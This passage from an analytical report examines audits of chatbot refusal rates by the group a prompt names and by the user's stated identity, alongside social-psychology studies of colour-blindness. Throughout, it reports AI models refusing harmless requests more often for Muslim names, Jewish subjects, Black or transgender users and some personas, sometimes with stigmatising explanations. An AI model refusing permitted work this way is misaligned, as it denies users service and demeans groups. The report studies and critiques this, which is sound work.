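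Reactions to colour-blind messages also depend on who sends them. Apfelbaum, Norton and Sommers describe research in which minority job applicants responded well to such messages from racially diverse organisations but were sceptical when the organisation was mostly White. They also describe a survey of 3,758 employees at a large healthcare organisation. Where White employees endorsed colour-blindness more strongly, their minority colleagues were less engaged and perceived more racial bias in the organisation. The survey can't show that the White employees' beliefs caused this, but both results suggest that people interpret a neutral-sounding policy using what they already know about whoever adopted it. Users who distrust a chatbot's maker may therefore be quicker to see a judgment in its refusals.

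Holoien and Shelton (2012), in *You deplete me*, also measured an effect on the other person in the conversation. White students read an editorial that promoted either colour-blindness or multiculturalism, the view that people should acknowledge and value group differences. Each then discussed racism and campus diversity for ten minutes with a White, Black or Asian student they hadn't met. This second student had read an unrelated article about local food. Afterwards both took the Stroop test, which measures how much longer people take to name the colour of a word's letters when the word spells a different colour. A longer delay suggests the person is mentally tired.

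The delay for minority students averaged 156 milliseconds if their White partner had read the colour-blind editorial and 106 if the partner had read the multicultural one. The White students' delays did not differ reliably. Judges who didn't know which editorial the White students had read also rated those who had read the colour-blind one as more prejudiced, at 1.85 against 1.43 on a seven-point scale. Holoien and Shelton suggest that minority students used up mental effort wondering whether their partner's behaviour was due to prejudice.

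This evidence is weak because it comes from only 45 interracial pairs, and the difference in rated prejudice narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, as did the link between rated prejudice and the delay. No White student in an interracial pair read a neutral article, so the multicultural editorial may have made conversations easier, rather than the colour-blind one making them harder. The researchers also told every pair to discuss race, so nobody avoided the subject. The experiment therefore bears on the burden of dealing with someone who plays race down, and only indirectly on the burden of dealing with someone who doesn't mention it.

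### Whether the findings carry over to chatbots

The finding that the impression people make by avoiding race depends on whether race is relevant rests mainly on two small experiments with American observers and a single game. Later work fits it reasonably well, including the ratings of people who declined to choose between faces, but nobody appears to have repeated the two experiments directly. Comparable experiments on religion or sexual orientation seem to be rare, if there are any. Their results might well differ because many people regard religion and sexuality as private, so avoiding them may seem tactful where avoiding an obvious physical feature would seem strained.

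Meyers and colleagues surveyed 306 people in Hawai‘i, California and Massachusetts and found that those who lived in more racially diverse areas endorsed colour-blindness less, whether they were White or Asian. Silence about race may therefore stand out more in Honolulu than in a mostly White town, and the same chatbot reply could make a different impression in each.

The finding applies to chatbots only if users see a refusal as somebody's choice, as observers of the guessing game could when a player didn't ask about race. A user who blames a faulty filter wouldn't see it that way, but one who thinks the company chose to avoid Islam could easily suppose that it was protecting its reputation, as the White players were.

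Users would also need to recognise that the subject was relevant and that the chatbot could have dealt with it. Relevance is usually clear when a user asks about Eid by name, but less so when a chatbot leaves something out of a longer answer, such as the religious differences between the two sides in a civil war. A reader who doesn't know about those differences won't notice the omission and can't draw any conclusion from it.

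When people avoid mentioning race, some of the effect on others may depend on their manner. In the 2008 experiments, White people who avoided mentioning race with a Black partner also showed more negative nonverbal behaviour, apparently because holding back an obvious question made it harder to control their behaviour. A chatbot has no facial expression or eye contact, so its avoidance might seem less hostile. But "I can't help with that" is easier to notice than a player's failure to ask about race. Only studies of people who have received refusals from chatbots can show which of these differences matters more.

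## Refusal rates by the group a prompt mentions

Chatbot users see only their own conversations, so only an audit can show whether a chatbot refuses more often when a prompt mentions Muslims than when it mentions Christians. The most informative audits for studying stigma use harmless prompts, because a model has no good reason to refuse them. Most of the models in these audits came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for chatbots in use in late 2026.

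### Ordinary sentences with different names

The most striking gap appears in Llama 2-Chat, a family of open models that Meta released in July 2023. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) gave these models innocuous sentences to complete, such as "Mohammed got into the plane to", and changed only the name. They derived each sentence from a stereotype in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic and neutral statements about minority groups. The plane sentence names no religion or ethnicity, but it comes from an entry that links Arabs with terrorism. Meta had also tested Llama 2 on ToxiGen and reported that the finished chat models gave no toxic replies.

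The researchers gave 1,792 prompts three times each to three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and to the earlier Llama 1, whose developers had put much less work into safety. They labelled all 21,504 replies by hand, separating ordinary refusals from "harmful refusals", in which the explanation itself makes a damaging association. One prompt asked the largest model to complete a sentence about what Mohammed had just signed up their kids to do. The model apologised and said it could not suggest activities that might promote violence. When the name was John, it suggested an art class at the local community centre.

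| Llama 2-Chat model (size in billions of parameters) | Muslim names: refusals | Muslim names: harmful refusals | White American names: refusals | White American names: harmful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| 13 | 27% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| 70 | 40% | 10% | 26% | 6% |

With both kinds of refusal counted together, the smallest model refused 31% of prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with White names, a ratio of about 15 to 1. The largest refused 50% and 32%, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The largest model therefore gave worse service to both groups, but when the smallest refused a prompt with a Muslim name, that was much stronger evidence that the name had caused the refusal.

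Harmful refusals are the clearest case of refusals that stigmatise through their own words. The name was apparently what triggered the refusal of the sentence about Mohammed's children, since nothing else in it suggests violence. The reply fits Corvi and colleagues' category of stigmatising a group as dangerous. Automatic checks can miss such replies. Chehbouni and colleagues ran the same type of toxicity classifier that Meta had used, and it scored every reply as non-toxic because the refusals were polite and mentioned safety and respect.

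Names associated with Black and Asian people also drew many refusals. One model refused to complete a sentence about which party DeAngelo supports, on the grounds that it could not promote any political party, but it completed the same sentence about John by making him a Democrat. Jewish names drew almost as few refusals as White ones. The researchers attributed this to how few stereotypes about Jews their sentences covered.

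These rates probably overstate how often a Muslim user would have been refused in ordinary use, because the researchers chose sentences close to known stereotypes. A request to plan an Eid assembly might have been refused less often than a sentence about Mohammed boarding a plane. The researchers also asked Llama 2 for the names, and for some groups they deliberately picked stereotypical ones. Still, the gap between Mohammed and John in the same sentence is hard to explain without the name.

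### Statements that name a group

Al Hasan and Biswas ran a much larger test, giving 21 open models the whole of ToxiGen, including about 125,000 harmless statements that mention 13 groups between them. Llama-3.1-8B, from July 2024, refused 8.6% of the harmless statements, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, the two highest rates for any group. When they used a second model to classify the replies, the overall rate was 8.7%, so the count of refusals seems reliable.

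Refusal rates varied more by model than by the group mentioned. Mistral-7B refused 1.3% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, Qwen-2.5-7B 3.3% and Llama-3-8B 17.1%. The European model Teuken-7B refused 32%, and the Indian model Airavata refused half.

A machine wrote separate statements for each group, so the prompts may differ in more than the group they mention. The statements about Jewish people might, for instance, mention persecution more often than those about Latinos, and a model that avoids that topic would then refuse more of them. Many are also assertions with no request attached, like the one from the writer who was proud to be Jewish, and it isn't obvious what a helpful reply would be. The 16.3% figure is a reason to suspect that Llama-3.1-8B treated Jewish subjects as sensitive, but a test that changed only the group named would be better evidence. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif,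 Sadek and colleagues, 2026) also reports a difference by nationality in a smaller test with matched wording, where the same model refused prompts about North Koreans roughly twice as often as prompts about Americans.

Refusals were much rarer on BOLD, a set of 7,201 sentence openings from Wikipedia about race, gender, professions, and political and religious ideologies. Llama-2-7B refused 8.9% of them, Llama-3-8B 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B 0.5%, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024, refused almost none. Meta's newer models seem better at continuing factual text about groups. But only 80 of the prompts concern religion, so a model could often refuse prompts about one faith and still have a very low overall refusal rate.

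### Identity questions in tests of over-refusal

Developers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) designed to identify exaggerated safety behaviour. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Two of the safe types concern groups. According to QCRI's *XS Test*, one asks about real forms of discrimination against nonsensical groups, and the other asks about nonsensical discrimination against real groups. An invented example of the first is "Why can't teapots vote?", and one of the second is "Why must Buddhists pay a tax on moonlight?" In principle, comparing refusals of the two types can show whether a model reacts to any talk of discrimination or to the name of a real group.

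XSTest is too small to compare refusal rates between groups. It has 25 prompts about real groups, so one refusal changes the rate by four percentage points, and any one religion can appear in only a few of those prompts. Recent models also refuse few XSTest prompts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) mentions concerns that XSTest has become less challenging for the best models.

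Later tests are often larger but don't necessarily cover identity better. According to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), other researchers have adapted XSTest to Singapore's culture and to Hindi, and PHTest uses language models to generate 3,260 harmless prompts that look harmful. Yuan, Nie and colleagues expanded XSTest's design to 340 safe prompts of 12 types in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), but none of the types concerns discrimination or social groups.

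Their results still bear on identity because 25 of the prompts are about history. One asks about the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosnian Muslims. Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that handles images and text, refused 12 of the 25, and DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model from the same year, refused five. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 refused none outright. A model that avoids questions about atrocities may have no rule about Muslims, but it will serve people worse if their recent history includes an atrocity.

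### Hateful prompts

Khorramrouz and Levy instead tested requests that chatbots should refuse. They sent their hateful requests about 41 groups to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, all released in 2024.

| Attribute | Groups the models refused most often to attack | Groups they refused least often to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and French people |
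| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Sexual orientation | Differed between models | Heterosexual people |

The main exception was GPT-4o, whose refusal rates did not differ by gender to a statistically significant degree. If it had treated the five gender groups the same, chance would have produced differences this large about 9% of the time, so a small disparity remains possible. The models also differed on some nationalities. After Mexicans, GPT-4o was especially likely to refuse prompts about Chinese people and Iranians, while Llama more often refused prompts about Ethiopians and Congolese people.

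Khorramrouz and Levy replaced "Jews" with "Jewish people" to test whether the word itself triggered refusals, and found no significant difference. They also combined identities. In prompts about Mexican men, one identity had a high refusal rate and the other a low one, and the combined rate usually fell between them. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised the rate substantially. Switching Gemini's adjustable safety filter from off to blocking only high-risk content barely changed the mix of replies, which suggests that most of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself.

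When a model refused a hateful prompt for every group, its refusal tended to be longer when the target was men. The reason is unclear. Each prompt ran only once per model, and most of the templates came from synthetic data, so small differences between similar groups mean little.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups, though their own breakdown supports this only weakly. Airavata produced harmful replies to 9% of hateful prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. But Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 0.06% of such prompts, compared with 0.19% of prompts about Jewish people, and DeepSeek-R1-7B showed the same pattern.

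### Protection or suspicion

A model with a high refusal rate on hateful prompts about Jews may be better at recognising antisemitism than hatred of Taoists, perhaps because its developers took antisemitism more seriously. Or it may have a worse reason for refusing, which is that it treats any mention of Jews as a sign of danger. Hateful prompts alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the model would refuse them in either case.

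Harmless prompts about a group can show differences between models that hateful prompts about the same group don't. In the invented figures below, both models refuse 95% of hateful prompts about Jews and 80% of those about Taoists, and they differ only in how they handle harmless prompts about Jews.

| Model | Hateful, Jews | Hateful, Taoists | Harmless, Jews | Harmless, Taoists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
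| A: recognises antisemitism better | 95% | 80% | 3% | 3% |
| B: suspicious of any mention of Jews | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how well someone tells two things apart, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. They convert the rates of correct and false alarms into positions on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtract the second from the first. A higher result means the person tells the two things apart better. Model A scores about 3.5 for Jews and 2.7 for Taoists, so it is better at recognising hatred of Jews. Model B scores about 2.8 and 2.7, so it is hardly any better at recognising hatred of Jews but refuses more readily when a prompt mentions them. This comparison assumes that hateful prompts about each group are equally easy to recognise.

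Khorramrouz and Levy did not test harmless prompts, so their results cannot show whether the refusals reflect suspicion or protection. The closest evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the same release as one of theirs. It refused harmless statements about Jewish people more often than those about any other group, but gave harmful replies to about one in 500 hateful prompts about Jewish people, compared with one in 2,500 about Muslims. That looks more like suspicion than protection. However, the two studies used different prompts and models of different sizes, and counts of harmful replies are much less reliable than counts of refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of harmful replies was ten times as high when measured with the second classifying model as with the first.

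Suspicion better explains Llama 2's refusals of sentences with Muslim names, because those sentences contained no hatred to recognise. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for the 2024 models' refusals of prompts about Muslims. Those models often refused hateful prompts about Muslims, but Muslims were not among the two groups with the highest refusal rates when Llama-3.1-8B was given harmless statements.

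Refusals meant only to protect people might still reasonably differ by group. One of Khorramrouz and Levy's templates asks for a news report hinting that a group is responsible for global conflicts. Propagandists have made that claim about Jews for generations, and people have acted on it, whereas few readers would believe it of Taoists. A model that weighed likely harm would refuse the report about Jews more firmly. Khorramrouz and Levy would rather have models judge a request by its content and intent than by the group it names. For this template their approach seems better, since refusing both reports would remove the disparity and few people have a good use for either.

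Unequal refusals of hateful prompts are also unlikely to stigmatise the groups that models refuse to attack. In the experiments on choosing between two faces, observers thought well of people who declined to make an unfair judgment, and a chatbot that refuses to insult Jews is doing something similar. Unequal refusals more directly harm the groups that models do insult.

### Moderation classifiers

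Moderation classifiers can also treat groups unequally. Proebsting and colleagues measured this using only text that the classifiers should have allowed. For each identity group, they divided the rate at which a service flagged text about that group by the rate at which it flagged all acceptable text in the dataset. If a service flagged 5% of acceptable text about non-Christian religions and 2% of all acceptable text, its score for that group would be 2.5. A score above 1 means the service suppresses acceptable speech about the group more often than acceptable speech overall.

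They applied this measure to nine groups, using seven datasets and services from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Seven of the groups had their speech suppressed more than usual, with slight variation between services. These included men and white people as well as women, non-white people and LGBT people, so part of the problem is that classifiers react to any mention of identity. The two exceptions were Christian and straight people, so the services penalized text about other religions but not text about Christianity.

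The reason for flagging also varied by group. Classifiers tended to mark text about non-Christian religions as hateful, text about disability as self-harm, and text about LGBT and straight people as sexual. A user who saw the category would learn more than one who saw only that the text was blocked. The datasets included film and television material, and the services often flagged violent scenes suitable for a PG-13 film, so a story about a Muslim family in a war could be flagged for both hate and violence. The services made fewer mistakes on AI-generated creative text than on short posts written by people.

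Which classifier a company buys also matters. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups and found that they often gave the same sentence very different scores, especially for certain groups. Some of the disagreement was over slurs in complimentary sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence calling the group great people, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

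Slurs are a hard case because members of the group they target sometimes use them with affection or pride. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether AI systems can recognise this. They used 300 social media posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. At least five members of the targeted group had labelled each post. The study tested four general-purpose models (including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1), four purpose-built moderation systems and Google's older Perspective service.

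None of the systems reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general-purpose ones. Chance and Chang also gave the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, but this changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

The community labels are uncertain. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected them for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, measured agreement between labelers on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random labeling and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The systems did worst on the slur whose labelers agreed least, so some of the disparity may come from the labels. Some systems also returned only a verdict of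 safe or unsafe, and Chance and Chang had to treat "unsafe" as meaning "derogatory", although a post can be unsafe for other reasons. Classifiers that block affectionate uses of a slur still silence members of the group, but it is less certain that they fail some communities more than others.

### Describing people in photographs

A prompt can also include a picture of someone from a group without naming the group. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave six older image-reading models pictures of people the researchers had classed as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Middle Eastern. They used ten pictures and ten neutral questions per group and ran each combination ten times, for 1,000 replies per group from each model. One question was what positive qualities the model could observe in the person.

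Four of the models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused often, and their rates varied by group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. The rates differed by group whether the question was about something visible in the picture or something the model could only guess at. They also differed when the researchers used real photographs instead of AI-generated pictures.

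Some of these refusals are sensible, because nobody can read a person's character from a face. Qwen2-VL's refusals were mostly safety disclaimers, which suggests that its developers had trained it to be careful about describing people. But a policy against guessing at character should apply equally to every face, and it doesn't justify refusing a question about what someone is wearing. Ten pictures per group is a small sample, so a few unusual images could account for some of the gap. Liao and colleagues also counted empty replies as refusals, and those made up about 8% of Qwen2-VL's output on these questions.

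A blind Asian user who uses such a model to describe family photographs might get no description of a relative half the time, and would have no way to tell whether the cause was the camera, the picture or the relative's face.

### Likely causes

These audits measured how models behave but did not examine their training data, so their explanations are partly guesswork. One likely cause is the words that tend to appear near a group's name in ordinary text. Proebsting and colleagues note that classifiers have often flagged sentences like "I'm gay" because people often use the word "gay" negatively online. They also cite earlier research in which language models associated Muslims with violence and terrorism.

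The results for names in the Llama 2 study fit this explanation. Among five Muslim names, the popular Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima drew more refusals than the less common Shaheen and Jafar. This difference makes more sense if each name carried its own associations than if the models followed a rule about Muslims, which should have affected all five names similarly. Some models, for example, linked Jafar with the villain of *Aladdin*.

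Safety training is another probable cause. Llama 1 never refused the sentences about Mohammed and John, though 6% of its completions were harmful, such as a claim that Esther did not understand the language because she was a woman and a Jew. Llama 2-Chat almost never produced harmful completions but refused often. Safety training therefore seems to have replaced insults with refusals without removing the association behind them. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that developers' examples of harmful requests concentrate on the groups that get the most public attention. If so, a model would detect abuse of those groups more reliably, but their names could also come to trigger refusals, as harmless wording did in Xue and colleagues' model.

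As evidence for this, Al Hasan and Biswas note that models from the same developer tend to refuse at similar rates, while models of the same size from different developers can refuse at very different rates. Rates still vary among one developer's models, though. Llama models refused between 2% and 17% of ToxiGen's harmless statements.

Benchmarks may have made the problem worse. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 was fitted too closely to the tests its developers used. A refusal is almost never toxic, so a model that refuses anything resembling a ToxiGen entry can get a perfect score. Developers looking at that score would have no reason to notice what happened to the sentence about Mohammed and the plane.

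Yuan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that single words can cause refusals. In one of their examples, a model refused to explain the history of the Taliban. They used software to find the words that contributed most to refusals and tested remedies such as telling models to ignore them. With these remedies, four Llama models answered substantially more safe prompts, though their refusals of unsafe prompts sometimes weakened too.

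A developer could test whether uneven refusals come from web text or from safety training by training two copies of the same model, one with the usual safety examples and one with examples balanced across groups, including harmless requests about each. If the second copy still refused harmless prompts about Muslims more often than those about Christians, the difference probably came from the web text.

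## Refusal rates by the identity of the person asking

A chatbot could answer questions about Islam and Christianity equally often and still refuse Muslim users more often than Christian ones. Audits test for this by repeating the same request and changing only the cues to the user's identity. Most state the identity in a short self-description, while others leave it unstated and write the request in a dialect associated with a group.

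A Muslim teacher and a Christian teacher can ask for exactly the same lesson on fractions, whereas requests about Eid and Easter can never match perfectly. If the model regularly refuses only one of the teachers, the cause must lie in the self-description. That cause may not be the teacher's identity, because self-descriptions can also differ in length, tone and other details that could affect the reply.

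### Early tests with invented biographies

Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions that tested truthfulness and factual knowledge. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B gave less accurate answers when the biography suggested little education, poor English or an origin outside the United States. The models were also more likely to withhold answers from these users and to talk down to them. Caution is a poor explanation for these refusals, because a factual question is no more dangerous when someone who left school early asks it.

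A language model wrote several of the biographies, using blunt phrases such as "very uneducated" and "speaks poor English" that few people would use about themselves. The researchers based others on real doctoral students from the US, Iran and China.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested a wider range of identities on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They had ChatGPT write five biographies for each group, including liberals and conservatives, men and women, four ethnic groups, three age bands and the fans of every National Football League team. They followed each biography with a request that the model sometimes refused, either for dangerous or illegal information or for one side of a divisive political argument.

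GPT-3.5 tended to refuse to argue for positions the user probably opposed. It refused 76% of requests for conservative positions when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. For liberal positions, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. A liberal student preparing for a debate would therefore have had more trouble getting arguments for the conservative side than a conservative student would. The user's stated politics did not reliably affect how often it refused requests for dangerous or illegal information.

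Li and colleagues then checked whether GPT-3.5 treated other details as clues to a user's politics. For each biography, they calculated how closely the refusal rates on each request correlated with the average rates for conservatives and with those for liberals. They then subtracted the liberal correlation from the conservative one to get a score. For example, a hypothetical biography with a conservative correlation of 0.7 and a liberal correlation of 0.5 would score 0.2, which means that GPT-3.5 treated this user more like a conservative than a liberal.

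Older users scored as more conservative than younger ones, and White users as more conservative than Black ones. Football fans scored as more conservative if their team's supporters leaned Republican, with a correlation of 0.42 across teams. A user who never mentions politics or ethnicity may therefore still reveal enough to change what a model refuses.

These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some test users and answered for others. GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men when they asked for dangerous or illegal information, and it refused Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups on every kind of request. These demographic results are less reliable than the political ones, because refusals of dangerous requests also differed between sets of biographies that described the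 same ethnic group, while refusals of political requests did not. Some of the apparent effect of gender or ethnicity could therefore come from the particular biographies that ChatGPT wrote.

The biographies also differed in unintended ways. Biographies of Asian Americans consistently named the family's country of origin, while those of Black and White Americans sometimes didn't. Women's biographies contained phrases such as "as a woman", but men's never mentioned gender.

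### Stating an identity or writing in a dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) used simpler self-descriptions. It gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, about 2,200 unfinished sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In three versions of the prompt, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In two others, the user gave no self-description but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") or in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. A sixth version used standard English and no self-description.

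Qwen never refused. The table shows the results for Gemma, with 2,201 replies in each row.

| What the user did | Refusal rate | Number of explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Said he was Black | 28.9% | 7 |
| Said he was White | 20.7% | 15 |
| Said he was Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 |
| Wrote in African American Vernacular English | 5.4% | 3 |
| Wrote in Singlish | 0.8% | 2 |
| Wrote in standard English with no self-description | 4.5% | 5 |

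The three self-descriptions differed by only one word, so the gap of eight percentage points between the Black and White users is good evidence that stated race affected Gemma's replies. Gemma answered 706 prompts in some versions and refused them in others. The study's totals imply that it refused nearly nine in ten of these when the user said he was Black, and a little over six in ten when he said he was White. Chance might explain a different reply to any one prompt, but it would not explain such a consistent difference between the groups.

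However, many of the 706 prompts reflect something other than race, because a prompt also qualified if Gemma answered it without a self-description and refused it with one. Adding a self-description had a larger effect than changing the race in it. The refusal rate was 4.5% for users who said nothing about themselves and 20.7% for users who said they were White.

About 98% of the refusals were replies such as "please provide the full prompt", and only 38 of the 13,206 replies explicitly declined to help. *Dialect vs Demographics* counts both kinds because the user goes without an answer either way. It also points out that real confusion about an unfinished sentence should have been equally common whatever race the user stated. That is a fair argument that race made a difference. The study suggests that safety training was responsible, but the argument doesn't show this.

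Another possibility is that a personal introduction makes a model more conversational. Gemma ended one answer about anarchism in Algeria by wishing the Black sales executive good luck with his work. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 used fewer stock refusals and more gentle changes of subject when users introduced themselves. A more conversational model might be more inclined to ask for the rest of an unfinished sentence, but this doesn't explain why it would do so most often for a Black user.

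If only refusals on grounds of safety, policy or propriety are counted, Gemma hardly ever refused, and the White user received the most refusals. The Black user more often had to ask twice. This is a quality-of-service harm, but a user who receives "please provide the full prompt" would probably conclude that the chatbot had misunderstood him, not that it disapproved of him.

*Dialect vs Demographics* also reports that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, but this is true of Singlish at most. Gemma refused the user who wrote in African American Vernacular English slightly more often than the one who wrote in standard English with no self-description. Dialect appears to lower refusals sharply only when the comparison is with a user who states his race. The study represented each dialect with one sentence, so the low rate for Singlish may depend on that sentence.

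A chatbot can answer one group of users as often as others and still treat them unequally in other ways. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which language models described African Americans favourably when the prompt named their race, but negatively judged people who wrote in African American dialect.

### Transgender and non-binary users

In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. They asked it to classify gender as one of two categories, using the same image and task but changing the stated identity to male, female, non-binary or transgender. GPT-4V refused significantly more often when the stated identity was transgender or non-binary, even when the request was harmless.

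These refusals affected people who already face stigma, and the image could not explain the difference. But the task was about gender, and a model might be more likely to refuse to sort a stranger into one of two categories when the user has just said that neither fits them. The user would still not get an answer that other people receive, but GPT-4V would not necessarily be more likely to refuse a transgender user a recipe or a lesson plan. Repeating the test with a request unrelated to gender would show whether the disparity extends beyond gender tasks.

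Luo and colleagues say the stated identity was the user's. If so, GPT-4V refused transgender and non-binary users more often. If the researchers had instead told GPT-4V to answer as a transgender person, a refusal might have meant only that it would not take on that role.

### Refusing to speak as someone

A chatbot's refusal to impersonate a member of a group is weak evidence about how it treats users from that group. If a researcher asks a chatbot to answer as a Muslim teacher would and it refuses, it has refused the researcher, who may not be Muslim. It may also have a reason to refuse that it wouldn't have if a Muslim teacher asked for help, because it would have to invent a Muslim's opinions and might produce a caricature.

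Refusing to impersonate some groups more often than others can still do harm. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human respondents, and a group that the model won't imitate will be missing from their results. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Understand What We Cannot Say?*, ran into this problem when they told several models to simulate women answering a 20-question survey about the stigma of having an abortion. They created 627 personas with the same mix of ages, races, education and religions as the 627 women in the original survey, and ran each persona three times.

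Llama-3.1-8B refused about 9% of personas on each run and refused 107 personas (17%) at least once. No other model, including the larger Llama-3.1-70B, refused any. The table shows which groups Llama-3.1-8B was most and least likely to refuse at least once.

| Characteristic | Highest refusal rate | Lowest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15 to 18 (60%) | 19 to 24 (7%) |
| Race | "Other" (75%) | White (8%) |
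| Education | Did not finish high school (61%) | Some college (4%) |
| Religiosity | Very religious (43%) | Somewhat religious (8%) |

Some refusals of teenage personas mentioned the involvement of a minor, which is an understandable reason for caution. But age does not explain the difference in refusal rates between education levels. Even if every teenager it refused had a high-school education or less, Llama-3.1-8B would still have refused at least 36% of the adults with that level of education, compared with 4% of personas with some college.

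Sharma and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1-8B refused most often when a persona combined several signs of social vulnerability, such as being young, less educated and non-White. Their figures only partly support this. The model refused college graduates four times as often as personas with some college, and non-religious personas three times as often as somewhat religious ones. For all four characteristics in the table, the group with the lowest refusal rate was the most common one in the sample. The model may therefore have been reacting to unusual profiles as well as vulnerable ones. Some groups were also small, with only 35 teenagers and 40 personas of "Other" race.

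### Refusals in the name of avoiding stigma

Llama-3.1-8B explained some of its refusals in the abortion survey as a way to avoid stigma. In one reply, it objected to "options that are stigmatizing towards individuals who have had abortions". The survey includes statements such as "I felt like a bad person" and "I felt ashamed about my abortion" because it measures how much stigma women experience. The model apparently treated questions about shame as attempts to shame someone.

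A similar mistake could do more harm in a real conversation. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she feels ashamed of her abortion and wants to talk about it. If the chatbot declines because the word "ashamed" is stigmatising, it treats her account of her feelings as unfit for discussion. Sharma and colleagues did not test conversations like this, so their results don't show how often it happens.

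In other replies, the same model refused on the grounds that it could not create content that "promotes or condones abortion". Filling in a survey does neither, and people usually speak of condoning something only if they think it is wrong. The model's explanations for refusing the same survey thus varied between protecting women who had had abortions and implying disapproval of what they had done. Neither explanation reliably shows why the model refused, but a reader who saw only the second could easily take it as a moral judgment.

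### How closely the tests resemble real use

Users seldom state their identity, so these tests probably exaggerate how often it affects a single exchange. But chatbots can also learn about users from passing details, as when a teacher mentions leaving early for Friday prayers or asks for help with an email signed "Fatima". Li and colleagues and *Dialect vs Demographics* both point to ChatGPT's memory, which can carry personal details from one conversation into later ones. If a detail like that triggered refusals, it could do so months after the user had mentioned it, and the user would be unlikely to connect the two.

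Realistic personas are hard to write. A bare label such as "I'm Black Male" lets researchers change one word at a time, but it sounds unnatural. A full biography sounds more natural, but it includes hometowns, hobbies and turns of phrase that may affect the reply. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write biographies and discarded some sets because they were so close to caricature. Biographies written by real members of each group would be more convincing, but an auditor would need many of them to separate the effect of identity from the effects of the other details.

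Results also depend heavily on the model. Gemma's refusal rate varied with the user's stated race, while Qwen never refused. In the abortion survey, all the refusals came from one small model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* compared 16 models using 15 personas that varied by gender, race, religion and disability, and found that personas affected refusals less in more capable models. It also found that the choice of model had a considerable effect, especially on tasks with sensitive content.

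That result is encouraging, but it doesn't directly show how models treat users. The models had to predict, for example, whether a person with a given identity would classify a text as offensive, so the identity belonged to a third person and not to the user. A model could refuse such predictions less often without treating its users more fairly. None of these studies tested how the leading chatbots of late 2026 treat users who state different identities.

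### Why these refusals come closest to a judgment on the person

When a chatbot refuses to plan an Eid assembly, its makers may only be worried about errors or complaints. That worry doesn't explain a refusal to give a Muslim teacher a lesson on fractions that the chatbot gives to everyone else. Such a refusal could be an accidental reaction to the word "Muslim". Otherwise, the model has most likely linked this kind of user with bad intentions, less ability to understand the answer, or a dislike of what the answer would contain, all of which are assumptions about the person.

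The studies contain possible examples of two of these. GPT-3.5's refusals to give liberals conservative arguments look like a guess about what those users wanted to hear. The models' withholding of facts from people with little education looks like a low estimate of what they could understand, particularly as the same models also talked down to them. This condescension fits Hellman's idea of demeaning treatment better than GPT-3.5's refusals do, which seem closer to flattery.

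Treating users differently is not always demeaning. A chatbot may reasonably decline to tell a 13-year-old something it would tell an adult, because age can affect whether the information is safe. A user's race doesn't affect whether it is safe to finish a sentence about anarchism. Cases in between are harder to judge. For instance, a user's religion might be a good reason to suggest a different recipe, but not to refuse the one the user asked for.

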